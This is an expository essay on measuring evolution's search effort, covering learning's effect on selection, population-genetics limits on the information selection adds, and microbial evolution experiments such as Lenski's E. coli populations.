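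Cotra thought that simulating the brains would probably take more computation than simulating their environment. She noted that game-playing AI systems need roughly as much computation as the games they play, and that environments made of text or mathematics need almost none. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that mimics nature most closely. They briefly considered avoiding a simulated environment by giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world. But robots would have to live in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments could take millions of years.

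The cost of the environment doesn't favour any unit of count. Writing it into the accounting identity gives

total computation = number of evaluations × length of each × (FLOP/s for the brain + FLOP/s for everything else).

A simulation of evolution needs an environment whether its search is measured as 10^31 lives or as 10^41 FLOP of brain activity. Shulman and Bostrom chose to count neurons because they expected simulated brains to take most of the computation. If the environment turned out to take ten million times as much computation as the brains, the same reasoning would support measuring the environment instead.

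### Learning as a kind of search

So far, the case for counting neural computation has been about how much computation is required, and has not addressed the objection's central claim. Lifetime learning challenges that claim directly. An animal that learns tries many behaviours, keeps the ones that work and may leave more offspring as a result. Its brain may then have done some of evolution's searching, even though its offspring do not inherit what it learned.

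This influence of learning on evolution is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Learning changes which animals reproduce, and therefore which genes spread by natural selection. This differs from Lamarck's discredited theory, in which parents pass on skills they have acquired.

The best-known demonstration is a small simulation in Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each with its own gene. The gene can take one of three forms: "1" means that the connection is present, "0" that it is absent, and "?" that learning sets it. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible patterns of connections is useful, and even a pattern with 19 of the 20 connections right is worthless.

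The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets up to 1,000 learning trials in its lifetime. In each trial, an organism sets its "?" connections at random. If this produces the useful pattern, it keeps those settings and stops. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of trials left when it succeeds. This value is 1 for an organism that never succeeds and 20 for one born with the useful pattern. Offspring inherit their parents' original genes, including the "?" connections.

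Hinton and Nowlan's evolutionary search never solved the problem without learning. When the organisms could learn, the wrong forms of the genes largely disappeared after far fewer than 2^20 organisms, the number of possible patterns. A run of 50 generations, for example, produces 50,000 organisms, about a twentieth of that number.

In 50 generations the organisms can make up to 50 million learning trials, nearly 50 times the number of patterns. So the search with learning uses few genomes but many trials.

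Hinton and Nowlan wrote that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to the search as producing and testing a whole new organism. Their starting population shows why. A quarter of its genes are right, a quarter are wrong, and half are question marks. In any trial, a given connection comes out right with probability

1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The chance of getting all 20 right is therefore 1 in 2^20, the same as for a new genome of random 1s and 0s. The first generation's million trials are nearly as good as a million new genomes for finding the useful pattern. They are slightly worse because all of an organism's trials share its fixed genes, so an organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. Only about three of the first thousand organisms have no wrong gene.

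A learning trial also takes much less time and energy than producing an organism. An animal needs food and time to grow, while a trial may take seconds. In this sense learning is a form of search, and counting only genomes leaves it out.

### How learning changes what selection can see

The population has to keep the useful pattern as well as find it. In a sexual population without learning, an organism with the right pattern will probably mate with one that lacks it, and their offspring will get a useless mixture of genes. Hinton and Nowlan point out that each successful organism must leave at least one successful descendant on average, or the pattern cannot spread however often it appears. In their simulation, the average was below one without learning and above one with it.

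Learning helps because it rewards genomes that are partly right. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that an incomplete set of the required genes gains a value it would otherwise lack. The simulation's fitness formula gives the size of this reward. The table shows how the average fitness of organisms with no wrong genes depends on the number of connections they have to learn.

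| Connections left to learning | Chance of success in one trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | Already correct | 20 |

Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which each point is a genome. Without learning, this landscape is flat apart from a single spike, so selection can't guide the search until an organism lands on the spike by luck. Learning surrounds the spike with a slope, because an organism with ten correct genes and ten question marks has nearly eight times the fitness of one that never finds the pattern, and each further correct gene raises its fitness further.

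Once most of the connections are set genetically, setting the rest adds little fitness. An organism that has to learn five connections is only 3% less fit than one born with all 20, and an organism that has to learn one is about 0.2% less fit. Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection in their simulation for fixing the last few connections in the genes, because organisms learned them so quickly that being born with them hardly helped.

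More learning can therefore lead to less genetic change. If the organisms had a million trials each instead of a thousand, those with ten question marks would nearly always find the pattern early in life, and selection would hardly distinguish them from organisms with none. Brain computation would go up while the pressure to improve these genes went down, which should not happen with a unit of search effort.

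How much the Baldwin effect matters in nature depends on the shape of real fitness landscapes. Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. They write that the effect is of little interest if natural landscapes already have gentle hills leading to good designs, because selection can then reach those designs without learning. If useful traits often need many genes to change together, learning may have been important. Evolution's success is a reason to think that the hills exist, but it doesn't show that they would exist without learning.

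The simulation also assumes that an organism can recognise the right pattern when it finds it. In a real animal this ability would have to evolve first. Another assumption, that organisms guess at random, understates the benefit of learning. A learner that improves step by step could do much better on a problem with more structure.

### Trials are not operations

The simulation gives a good reason to count learning trials alongside genomes, but much less reason to count FLOP. A child who tries three ways of opening a box has made three trials, however much computation the child's brain did in the process. A human brain performing the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s uses most of that computation to see, move and do things it already knows how to do, so it tries far fewer than 10^15 behaviours per second.

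Total neural computation is an especially poor measure of learning because nearly all of that computation happens in very small animals. *C. elegans*, for example, can learn simple associations, but its neurons are controlling movement and feeding most of the time.

The results of learning also reach the genes in a compressed form. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism can try up to a thousand patterns, but selection depends only on *n*, the number of trials left after it finds the correct one. Two organisms that succeed on the same trial have the same expected number of offspring, even if they tried different patterns beforehand. The next generation inherits no record of the failures and may repeat them.

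### Evolving networks that go on to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026) used ordinary neural networks to study the same interaction in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They treated a network's starting weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections) as its genes. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, and then scored it. The best three networks became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights from before training, with random noise added, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to the next generation.

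One of the tasks was to learn which attributes go with which items, for example that a canary can fly. Midler and Vazquez ran populations of 100 networks for 4,000 generations and trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The evolved networks did not perform well before training, and their errors at that stage stayed level or even increased over the generations. But they learned much faster. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 epochs on average to master the task, and one from the last generation needed 148.

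The search used far more training than this. It tested 400,000 networks for 100 epochs each, or 40 million epochs in total. It saved about 1,450 epochs on each network trained afterwards, so it would take some 28,000 more networks to save as much training as the search used. Nearly all the computation went into lifetime learning, which affected inheritance in each generation only by determining which three networks became parents and in what proportions.

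On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the combination of evolution and learning failed. The networks it evolved kept the pole up for about 5 time steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained networks. Evolution alone and gradient descent alone each reached 1,000. Midler and Vazquez found signs that the networks from the combination had a consistent strategy that overlapped with that of the successful networks, but they did not test whether these networks would learn to balance the pole faster.

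The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews in August 2026, and its editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked how much selection contributed to the results. To test this, the reviewer proposed a comparison in which a single network repeatedly gets a little training and some random noise, without any competition between networks. The reviewer also doubted that a genome could carry a complete set of network weights, and thought it more realistic to evolve networks on many tasks and then see how they learn a particular one.

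The other reviewer considered the algorithm a rediscovery. Hinton and Nowlan had already let organisms inherit the starting point for learning without inheriting what their parents learned, and machine-learning researchers had published very similar methods by 2020. The reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on the settings. The networks got 100 epochs of training per generation, and the fastest learners needed 148 to master the task, so slightly more training might have given a very different outcome. The reviewer suggested repeating the experiment with different amounts of training per generation. This would also help in choosing units, because it would vary the amount of lifetime learning while keeping the numbers of genomes and generations the same.

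## Population genetics on how much selection can learn in a generation

Selection acts only through differences in reproduction, which limits how fast information can enter a genome. Since 1957, population geneticists have calculated this limit in several ways, and their answers range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation.

### One bit for each halving

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the remaining possibilities. *Genetic information* is the number of bits that selection has put into a genome by favouring some variants over others.

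The simplest case is a large asexual population with 1,024 equally common genotypes. Suppose every organism leaves two offspring, and the less fit half of the offspring die before they can breed. Only 512 genotypes remain. Specifying the genotype of a random member took ten bits and now takes nine, so selection has supplied one bit. After ten generations only one genotype is left, and selection can do nothing more until mutation produces new variants.

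If each parent leaves *m* offspring and one in *m* survives, the limit is log2 *m* bits per generation. Real populations fall short of this limit because it assumes that every death removes a less fit genotype. Deaths from bad luck add no information, and deaths from new harmful mutations only preserve information the genome already had. In the blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the limit for a whole mammalian gene pool at one bit per generation and says that most selection goes into maintaining existing information.

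### The price of replacing a gene

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Carriers of the old version have to die or fail to breed more often than carriers of the new one, and the species has to make up the loss with surplus births. A species' reproductive capacity therefore limits how fast it can adapt, as a review essay in Inference explains.

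The calculation is short for organisms with one copy of each gene. Let *p* be the share of the population with the new version, and let the old version reduce survival by a small fraction *s*. In each generation selection kills a share *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, and *p* rises by *s* × *p*(1 − *p*). The deaths are 1/*p* times the rise. Adding them up from a starting share *p*0 until everyone has the new version gives

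total selective deaths = ln(1/*p*0) × population size.

A gene that starts in one individual in a million therefore needs selective deaths totalling about 14 times the population size to spread through the population. This total doesn't depend on the advantage *s*, because weaker selection kills fewer organisms per generation but takes more generations. In animals with two copies of each gene, the total also depends on how strongly a single copy of the new version affects its carrier, and Haldane took 30 as a typical value. If selection can kill a tenth of the population in each generation, one replacement takes 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations. Several replacements can overlap, but the selective deaths in each generation are then divided among them.

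Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, converted this cost into bits. His definition of genetic information, which Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, sets out, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. A gene that goes from a share *p*0 to the whole population then supplies log2(1/*p*0) bits, which is Haldane's cost divided by ln 2. The rate of accumulation is

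*H* = *L* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × *L* bits per generation,

where *L* is the fitness that the population gives up in each generation to replace genes. Kimura calculated *L* = 0.199 from Haldane's one replacement per 300 generations and a hypothesis that mutation rates and dominance evolve so as to keep total losses of fitness low. The result is 0.29 bits per generation, or on the order of 10^8 bits (about 12 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That total fits a generation time of about a year.

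The 10^8 bits may not all be stored in the DNA. At 0.29 bits per generation and one replacement per 300 generations, selection would supply 87 bits per replacement, but a single DNA letter can hold only two bits because it has four possible values. If each replacement changed one letter, 500 million generations would have fixed about 1.7 million letters, or 3.3 million bits. It is therefore safer to treat Kimura's figure as an upper limit on the information selective deaths could have supplied than as an estimate of how much a genome contains.

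Haldane's cost is also a reason not to credit selection with every change in DNA. According to *Inference*, it was Kimura's main reason for proposing the neutral theory, in which most replacements of DNA letters happen by genetic drift.

### Worden's limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit he first published in 1995. He measures information in bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. Compared with a species split evenly between blue and brown eyes, a species with only blue eyes has one more bit of what he calls genetic information in the phenotype. Halving the spread of body weights in a species also adds a bit.

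If a mating pair has *n* offspring on average, Worden's long-run limit is about log2(*n*/2) bits per generation, shared across all the traits under selection. This is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. He argued that the limit also holds for sexual reproduction, though he accepted that his mathematics was not rigorous. A species can exceed the limit for a while by recovering something it had lost. For example, if a single gene had switched off moles' eyes, their descendants could regain this complicated organ within a few generations.

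Worden then applies the limit to brains. He assumes about 100 million generations since the Cambrian and allows the brain a tenth of a bit in each, which caps the design of any animal brain at about 10 million bits. The range of generation counts given earlier, 2 × 10^8 to 4 × 10^9, would raise the cap to between 20 and 400 million bits. At the same rate, and with 25 years per generation, the two million years of rapid human brain growth would have added about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Worden concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and mainly have more of the same circuits.

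### What sex does in MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, each genome has *G* bits, each bit is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survive to breed.

Without recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, new variation comes only from mutation. Suppose a fraction *f* of the bits are good and each child has *u* mutated bits on average. Most mutations do harm once more than half the bits are good, so the average child is worse than its parent by *u*(2*f* − 1). Children also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of about √*u*, and keeping the better half raises the average by roughly that much. The net gain is

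√*u* − *u*(2*f* − 1), which is at most 1 / (4(2*f* − 1)).

The gain is one good bit per generation when five-eighths of the bits are good, half a bit when three-quarters are, and a quarter of a bit when nearly all are. After a brief burst at the start, the rate does not depend on the length of the genome. A random genome of 10^8 bits takes about 10^8 generations to become perfect.

With recombination, a child takes each bit from one parent or the other. In a random population with genomes of *G* bits, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G*, which is 4,000 good bits for a genome of 10^8 bits. Selection narrows the spread, but recombination restores most of it by shuffling the survivors' genes, so the next generation can also make a large gain. Every bit is good after about 2√*G* generations,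 or 20,000 for this genome, if the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance.

MacKay's good bits are not quite bits of information, so gaining many of them in one generation does not necessarily break the rule that killing half the offspring supplies one bit. In the first generation, the good version of each gene goes from 50% of the population to 50.004%, which gives almost no information about which version is good. Summed over all 10^8 genes, that is about half a bit. Later generations supply much more, because shifting the good version from 90% to 91% removes more uncertainty than shifting it from 50% to 51%. By the end, the population has stored 10^8 bits, an average of 5,000 per generation.

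Worden rejects the result because he thinks additive fitness is absurd. A protein works only if it folds properly, and folding is not a sum of independent contributions from its letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness is at least a product of many terms, which is zero if any term is zero. He thinks the problem is worse for eyes and brains, whose parts have to fit together.

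The objection is strongest for parts that are useless alone. It is weaker when the effects of genes simply multiply, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If every good gene multiplies fitness by 1.01, the organisms rank in the same order as if each gene added one point, and MacKay's model depends only on that ranking. Many traits, such as height, vary through a large number of genes with small effects. MacKay's rate is therefore more plausible for adjusting an existing brain than for evolving a new kind of circuit.

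Worden also argues that sex cannot make a good variant spread faster. In his example, an innovation needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each adding 2%, and each stage takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The total is 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time the variants take to appear. But the example follows only one trait. In a sexual species, good variants of many genes can spread at the same time and end up in the same animals. Without sex, these variants compete unless they arise in the same lineage.

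### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that, unlike the early ones, includes population size. They imagine running evolution many times from the same start, with and without selection, and measure in bits how far the two sets of outcomes differ. If selection fixes *n* DNA letters exactly and leaves the rest to chance, it has accumulated 2*n* bits. If it only makes some letters a little more likely than others at a position, that position adds less than 2 bits.

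Their bound on the information gained in one generation is

*k* × *N* × *C* bits.

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects the choice of both parents. *C*, the cost of selection, measures how unequally the genotypes reproduce. It is the sum of *x* × *w* × log2 *w* over all genotypes, where *x* is a genotype's share of the population and *w* is its expected number of offspring relative to the average.

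If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, *C* is one bit. If half leaves 10% more than average and half leaves 10% less, *C* is only about 0.007 bits. Even so, a sexual population of 10,000 could gain up to 140 bits per generation. The limit grows with population size because forming the next generation takes *kN* separate draws of a parent, and the slight biases that selection gives each draw add up.

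The early results correspond to very strong selection. Suppose a single individual in a population of *N* has a useful gene. Without selection, the gene has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over. Selection can guarantee that it does by letting only that individual breed, but then it gains just one bit per unit of cost. Much of its effect is to make the gene spread faster, which doesn't change the outcome. Weak selection mainly changes the odds that the gene takes over, and can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues use this difference to explain why Kimura and Worden, who ignored random variation in gene frequencies, found much lower limits.

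The bound is also consistent with MacKay's rate. In his model *C* is one bit, so storing 10^8 bits in 20,000 generations takes a population of at least about 2,500.

Selection may not come near such a bound. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a species with an effective population size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 could in theory accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and some of it probably reversed earlier gains. Mutation is another obstacle. In their simulations of a single gene, information builds up over about 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At the mammalian rate of about 10^-8 errors per letter copied, this is about 100 million generations, a hundred times as many as in their example.

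### What a larger population adds

Population size affects the search even before selection acts, because more births bring more mutations. In a species with 10,000 members, each with two copies of the genome, a particular change to a particular letter arises about once in 15,000 generations. With a billion members, it arises about seven times per generation.

Chance then eliminates most useful mutations while they are still rare. A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage *s* becomes established with a probability of only about 2*s*, an approximation Haldane derived in 1927. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has to arise some 50 times before one copy is likely to survive. This takes about 750,000 generations in the small species and eight in the large one.

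A larger population can shorten the wait for a useful mutation, but it does very little to help the mutation spread. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes roughly 2,000 generations to spread from one copy to half of a billion animals, and doubling the population makes this slightly longer. Sex allows other mutations to spread at the same time, but an improvement that depends on an earlier one still has to wait for it.

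Effective population size also determines how small an advantage selection can act on. Drift dominates when the advantage, *s*, is well below 1/*N*, where *N* is the effective size. In an organism with one copy of each gene, a mutation with a 0.1% advantage is only about 10% more likely to take over than a neutral one at an effective size of 100, but about 20 times more likely at 10,000. Many small improvements that selection can favor in a large species are therefore left to drift in a small one. The supply of mutations depends on the number of births, while drift depends on the effective size, so a species with a huge population that often crashes can produce many slight improvements and lose most of them.

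### Where brains enter the formulas

These limits depend on numbers of offspring, differences in reproduction, population size, genome length and mutation rate, but not on brain computation. Two species with the same values for these factors have the same limits, even if the animals in one perform 10^11 times as much neural computation as those in the other.

Brain computation can still affect the result by changing who reproduces. A brain that can make use of good eyesight turns a genetic difference in eyesight into a difference in number of offspring, which raises *C*. A brain that lets a short-sighted animal find food just as well lowers *C*, much as learning weakened selection on the last few connections in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

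More recent approaches also leave out brain computation. In *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information*, Frank (2009) argues that Fisher information is the natural measure for selection. In statistics, Fisher information describes how sharply data can distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity. Ogbunugafor and Mian (2022) treat selection and drift as an algorithm that learns which genotype is superior, and compare its efficiency with that of a Bayesian learner. Both approaches describe learning by a population rather than by individual animals.

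### The human genome as a test case

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 pairs of DNA letters. At two bits each, its capacity is 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) reports that at least 7% of the genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there typically reduce fitness. Seven per cent of 750 megabytes is about 52 megabytes, or 4.2 × 10^8 bits.

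| Assumed rate | Bits per generation | Generations needed for 4.2 × 10^8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | 1.4 × 10^9 |
| Half the offspring die, no sex | 1 | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| The weak-selection example of Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 7 × 10^5 |
| MacKay's model with sex | About 10,000 on average | 4 × 10^4 |

All four rates are possible within the range of generation counts since the first neurons, though the two slow ones require a large part of it. The slow rates would be easier to reconcile with the low end of the range if much of the information is older than neurons, as it must be for the genes that run the basic chemistry of cells. At the two fast rates, so many generations are left over that their number no longer limits how much information selection could have stored.

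Selection must also preserve the information already in the genome against mutation. In the simplest account, each harmful mutation takes one selective death to remove, and a species can maintain only about 1/μ functional letters. With μ = 10^-8 this is 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes, which is Yudkowsky's upper bound and about half of the 52 megabytes above. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that a computer simulation contradicted his calculation, but adds that this does not show that the true amount is larger. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection with recombination can maintain far more information than the simple account allows, and that other factors, such as genome length, probably limit the amount more.

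The 52 megabytes may be a poor measure. Peck and Waxman call this way of counting naive, because the effect of one letter often depends on others. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of evolution that starts from a random genome. If letters act independently, selection must change about three-quarters of them to reach the best genome. If every letter affects the value of every other, evolution stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) changes in a genome of *L* letters, because any further single change would then be harmful. For a bacterium with five million letters, this is about 17 changes.

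Nearly all the letters of the resulting genome are still the random ones from the start, but every letter is under purifying selection, so the naive count gives ten million bits. Real genomes lie between the two extremes. Hledík and colleagues add that many functional stretches could work with different sequences, so they contain less than two bits per letter, while regions with no detectable selection could together contain a lot of information. Peck and Waxman instead propose measuring how much the theory of natural selection reduces our uncertainty about which organisms we will find in a given environment.

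### Stored bits and tested candidates

Even if we knew exactly how much information genomes store, we would not know how many organisms evolution had to test. In a comment on Yudkowsky's argument, Phil Goetz points out that if *n* organisms compete in pairs, the *n*/2 contests each produce one bit. A million organisms therefore produce half a million bits of results. In the simplest asexual population, killing the less fit half stores only one bit in the genomes, because most of the contests give redundant results or depend on luck.

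The number of tests also depends on whether partial designs are useful. Worden's 40-bit innovation has about a 10^-12 chance of appearing all at once, so random guessing would take about a trillion candidates to find it. If it can be built in ten four-bit stages, each useful on its own, each stage takes about 16 candidates, and the genome ends up with the same 40 bits after about 160.

Worden uses the same reasoning against a theory that the capacity for recursive grammar arose in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. If the change needed 24 bits and about 2^13 people were breeding, he calculates a chance of 2^13 × 2^-24 = 2^-11, or about one in 2,000. But this is the chance in one generation, and 200,000 years contain about 8,000 generations. If every birth were a fresh random draw, the change would have appeared about four times. Real births are mostly small variations on their parents,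 so the true chance could be far lower, or higher if the parents were already close to having the change, and we can't tell which from the number of bits alone.

The same uncertainty is enormous for the human genome. Random guessing would have taken about two billion candidates in total if selection had assembled the 4.2 × 10^8 bits in useful steps of four bits, and about 10^19 if every step had needed 40 bits at once.

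## Experiments with microbes on population size and generations

Bacteria and yeast have no neurons, so they add nothing to evolution's total brain computation. Experimenters can control their population size and number of generations, and can therefore study what extra organisms and extra generations contribute to adaptation without brain computation.

### Twelve populations of E. coli

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and they are still evolving. The strain reproduces only asexually and cannot exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that he designed the experiment to explore how quickly and repeatably evolution proceeds in a simple, well-controlled environment.

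Every day, researchers move 1% of each population, about 5 million cells, into a flask of fresh medium. The cells multiply to 5 × 10^8 and then run out of the small amount of glucose in the medium. Growing a hundredfold takes log2 100, or about 6.6, doublings, so each population goes through about 6.6 generations a day (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*). The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

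*Return of the coli*, from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), reports that the count resumed at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after a move between laboratories, and has since passed 82,500. That is about a third as many generations as our ancestors went through in the last six million years. Each population has produced about 6 × 10^12 cells so far.

Researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in the same flask as their revived ancestors. All twelve populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. By 20,000 generations they grew about 70% faster than the ancestor, and at 60,000 they were still improving. Izutsu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to diminishing returns, meaning that a useful mutation tends to help less in a genome that is already fit. A thousand generations early in the experiment therefore brought much more improvement than a thousand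 late in it, although about the same number of cells were born in each period.

### Citrate

The medium also contains more than ten times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't take citrate into the cell. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that for more than 30,000 generations no population evolved this ability, though billions of mutations occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population contained cells that could grow on citrate. Their descendants came to make up most of that population, which grew several times larger.

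Genome sequencing later showed that the immediate cause was a duplication, which had put a copy of an existing citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. The new ability was weak at first, but further copies of the duplicated DNA strengthened it.

The wait may have been long because the mutation was extremely rare, or because an ordinary mutation depended on earlier ones in the same lineage. The population took about 4,700 days to reach generation 31,500 and produced some 2.3 × 10^12 cells in that time. At the strain's rate of about 10^-10 mutations per DNA letter, each possible single-letter change would have occurred roughly 80 times. If one such change had been enough, citrate users should have appeared much earlier, and in more than one flask.

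### Replaying the experiment

To choose between the explanations, Blount and colleagues revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and looked for new citrate users among their descendants. If the decisive mutation was merely rare, the ancestor should have been as likely to produce it as any later cell. If it depended on earlier mutations, only cells from later samples should have had a good chance.

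Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 cells from 60 clones that dated from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to evolve citrate use, though they still rarely did. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely had arisen by generation 20,000. Zimmer (2008) reports in *A New Step In Evolution* that a total of 40 trillion cells from 12 starting points yielded only a handful of citrate users.

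The researchers tested more than three times as many cells from the ancestor as the successful population had produced by generation 31,500, without success. Searches with the same number of organisms can differ greatly in their chance of success, depending on what those organisms inherit.

Suppose a trait needs two particular mutations, each with a chance of 10^-10 per birth. A search that starts from the ancestor every time needs about 10^20 births to get both in one cell. But if the first mutation is useful by itself and spreads, nearly every later birth needs only the second, which reduces the total by nearly 10^20 births. Each mutation then takes about 10^10 births to appear, or 20 days in one of Lenski's flasks, and a first mutation with a 10% advantage takes about 200 generations to spread. Chance losses lengthen the process somewhat.

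The replays do not show which earlier mutations mattered, or why. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, attribute the delay partly to competition. They argue that the lineage had to keep its potential for using citrate until competition subsided, because a weak ability to use citrate would have had little chance while rival lineages were still making large gains in growth on glucose.

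### A faster route to the same trait

Other researchers have obtained citrate users much sooner. In 2016, a team that included Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde selected directly for growth on citrate and found mutants in as few as 12 to 100 generations. Taylor describes the dispute that followed in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*. Minnich and Hovde challenge the view that the trait depended on an unusual history in their 2025 letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They also note that no other population in Lenski's experiment has evolved the trait since. The other eleven populations have now produced more than 6 × 10^13 cells in total.

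The faster result weakens any claim that *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations to evolve citrate use. The number depends heavily on the conditions, because a weak ability to use something else brings little benefit in a flask that gets fresh glucose every day. The faster result doesn't explain the difference between early and late clones in the replays, since Blount and colleagues were comparing bacteria of different ancestry. It is encouraging for someone who wants to repeat evolution's results with fewer resources, because selecting directly for the desired trait cut the number of generations by a factor of several hundred.

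### Why a larger population helps less and less

In a small population, useful mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. Doubling the number of births then doubles the number of useful mutations and makes adaptation about twice as fast. This stops being true once several useful mutations are present at once. In an asexual population, two that arise in different cells can't end up in the same genome, so their lineages compete until at most one is left, a process geneticists call *clonal interference*.

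Interference is severe in Lenski's flasks. Izutsu and colleagues use an estimate of 1.7 × 10^-6 useful mutations per genome copied, or about 850 a day in each population. Nearly all disappear, some by chance in the daily dilution and others because a better lineage displaces theirs. In simulations with this rate, the winning lineage had usually gained a second useful mutation before its rivals died out, and in one case it had seven.

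In 1999, Arjan de Visser and colleagues tested how much a larger supply of mutations speeds up adaptation. They evolved small and large populations of *E. coli*, some from a strain already well adapted to the medium and some from one that was not. They also raised the mutation rate about thirtyfold in some populations by using bacteria that lacked a DNA repair gene. Adaptation sped up in proportion to the supply of mutations only when the population was small or well adapted from the start. Large, poorly adapted populations reached a maximum rate of adaptation that extra mutations did not raise.

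A higher mutation rate can even be harmful, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018) compares four strains with different mutation rates. After 1,000 generations, the two with the higher rates were ahead. The strain with the highest rate then stopped improving, and by generation 3,000 it was less fit on average than the other three. A larger population doesn't have this drawback, because it produces more mutations in total without adding more to each genome.

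Michael Desai, Daniel Fisher and Andrew Murray worked out in 2007 how the speed of adaptation should depend on population size when one lineage can collect several useful mutations before any of them has taken over. In the simplest version of their theory, every useful mutation gives the same advantage *s* and arises at a rate *U* per genome. A population of *N* then gains fitness at a rate of about

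*s*² × [2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)] / [ln(*s*/*U*)]² per generation.

The speed increases with the logarithm of the population size, *N*, so multiplying *N* by ten always adds the same amount. The table gives the result for an advantage of 1% and one useful mutation per million births.

| Population size | New useful mutations per generation | Fitness gain in 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 | 1.1% |
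| 10^8 | 100 | 2.2% |
| 10^12 | 1,000,000 | 4.3% |

The first doubling of speed takes 100 times as many organisms, and the second takes a further 10,000-fold increase. Running the smallest population for four times as many generations would produce about the same gain as the largest, with a 250,000th of the births. The formula assumes that useful mutations never run out or become less valuable, so real populations would gain less from extra generations than this suggests.

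Desai, Fisher and Murray tested the theory on asexual budding yeast, which they grew on limited glucose at a range of population sizes and mutation rates. The yeast evolved mainly by accumulating several mutations of moderate effect, and adapted at speeds that agreed with the logarithmic rule. The results did not fit earlier models of clonal interference, in which mutations spread through the whole population one at a time.

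### More generations from the same number of births

The experiment by Izutsu and colleagues comes closest to varying generations alone. They evolved 48 populations of *E. coli* for 150 days and varied the share of each population that they moved to a new flask. Every population grew back to 5 × 10^8 cells each day, whatever the share. A smaller share contained fewer cells, and so less genetic variety, but those cells went through more generations before the food ran out.

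| Daily dilution | Cells left after dilution | Generations in 150 days | Cells born in 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^8 | 150 | 3.8 × 10^10 |
| 8-fold | 6 × 10^7 | 450 | 6.6 × 10^10 |
| 100-fold | 5 × 10^6 | 1,000 | 7.4 × 10^10 |
| 1,000-fold | 5 × 10^5 | 1,500 | 7.5 × 10^10 |

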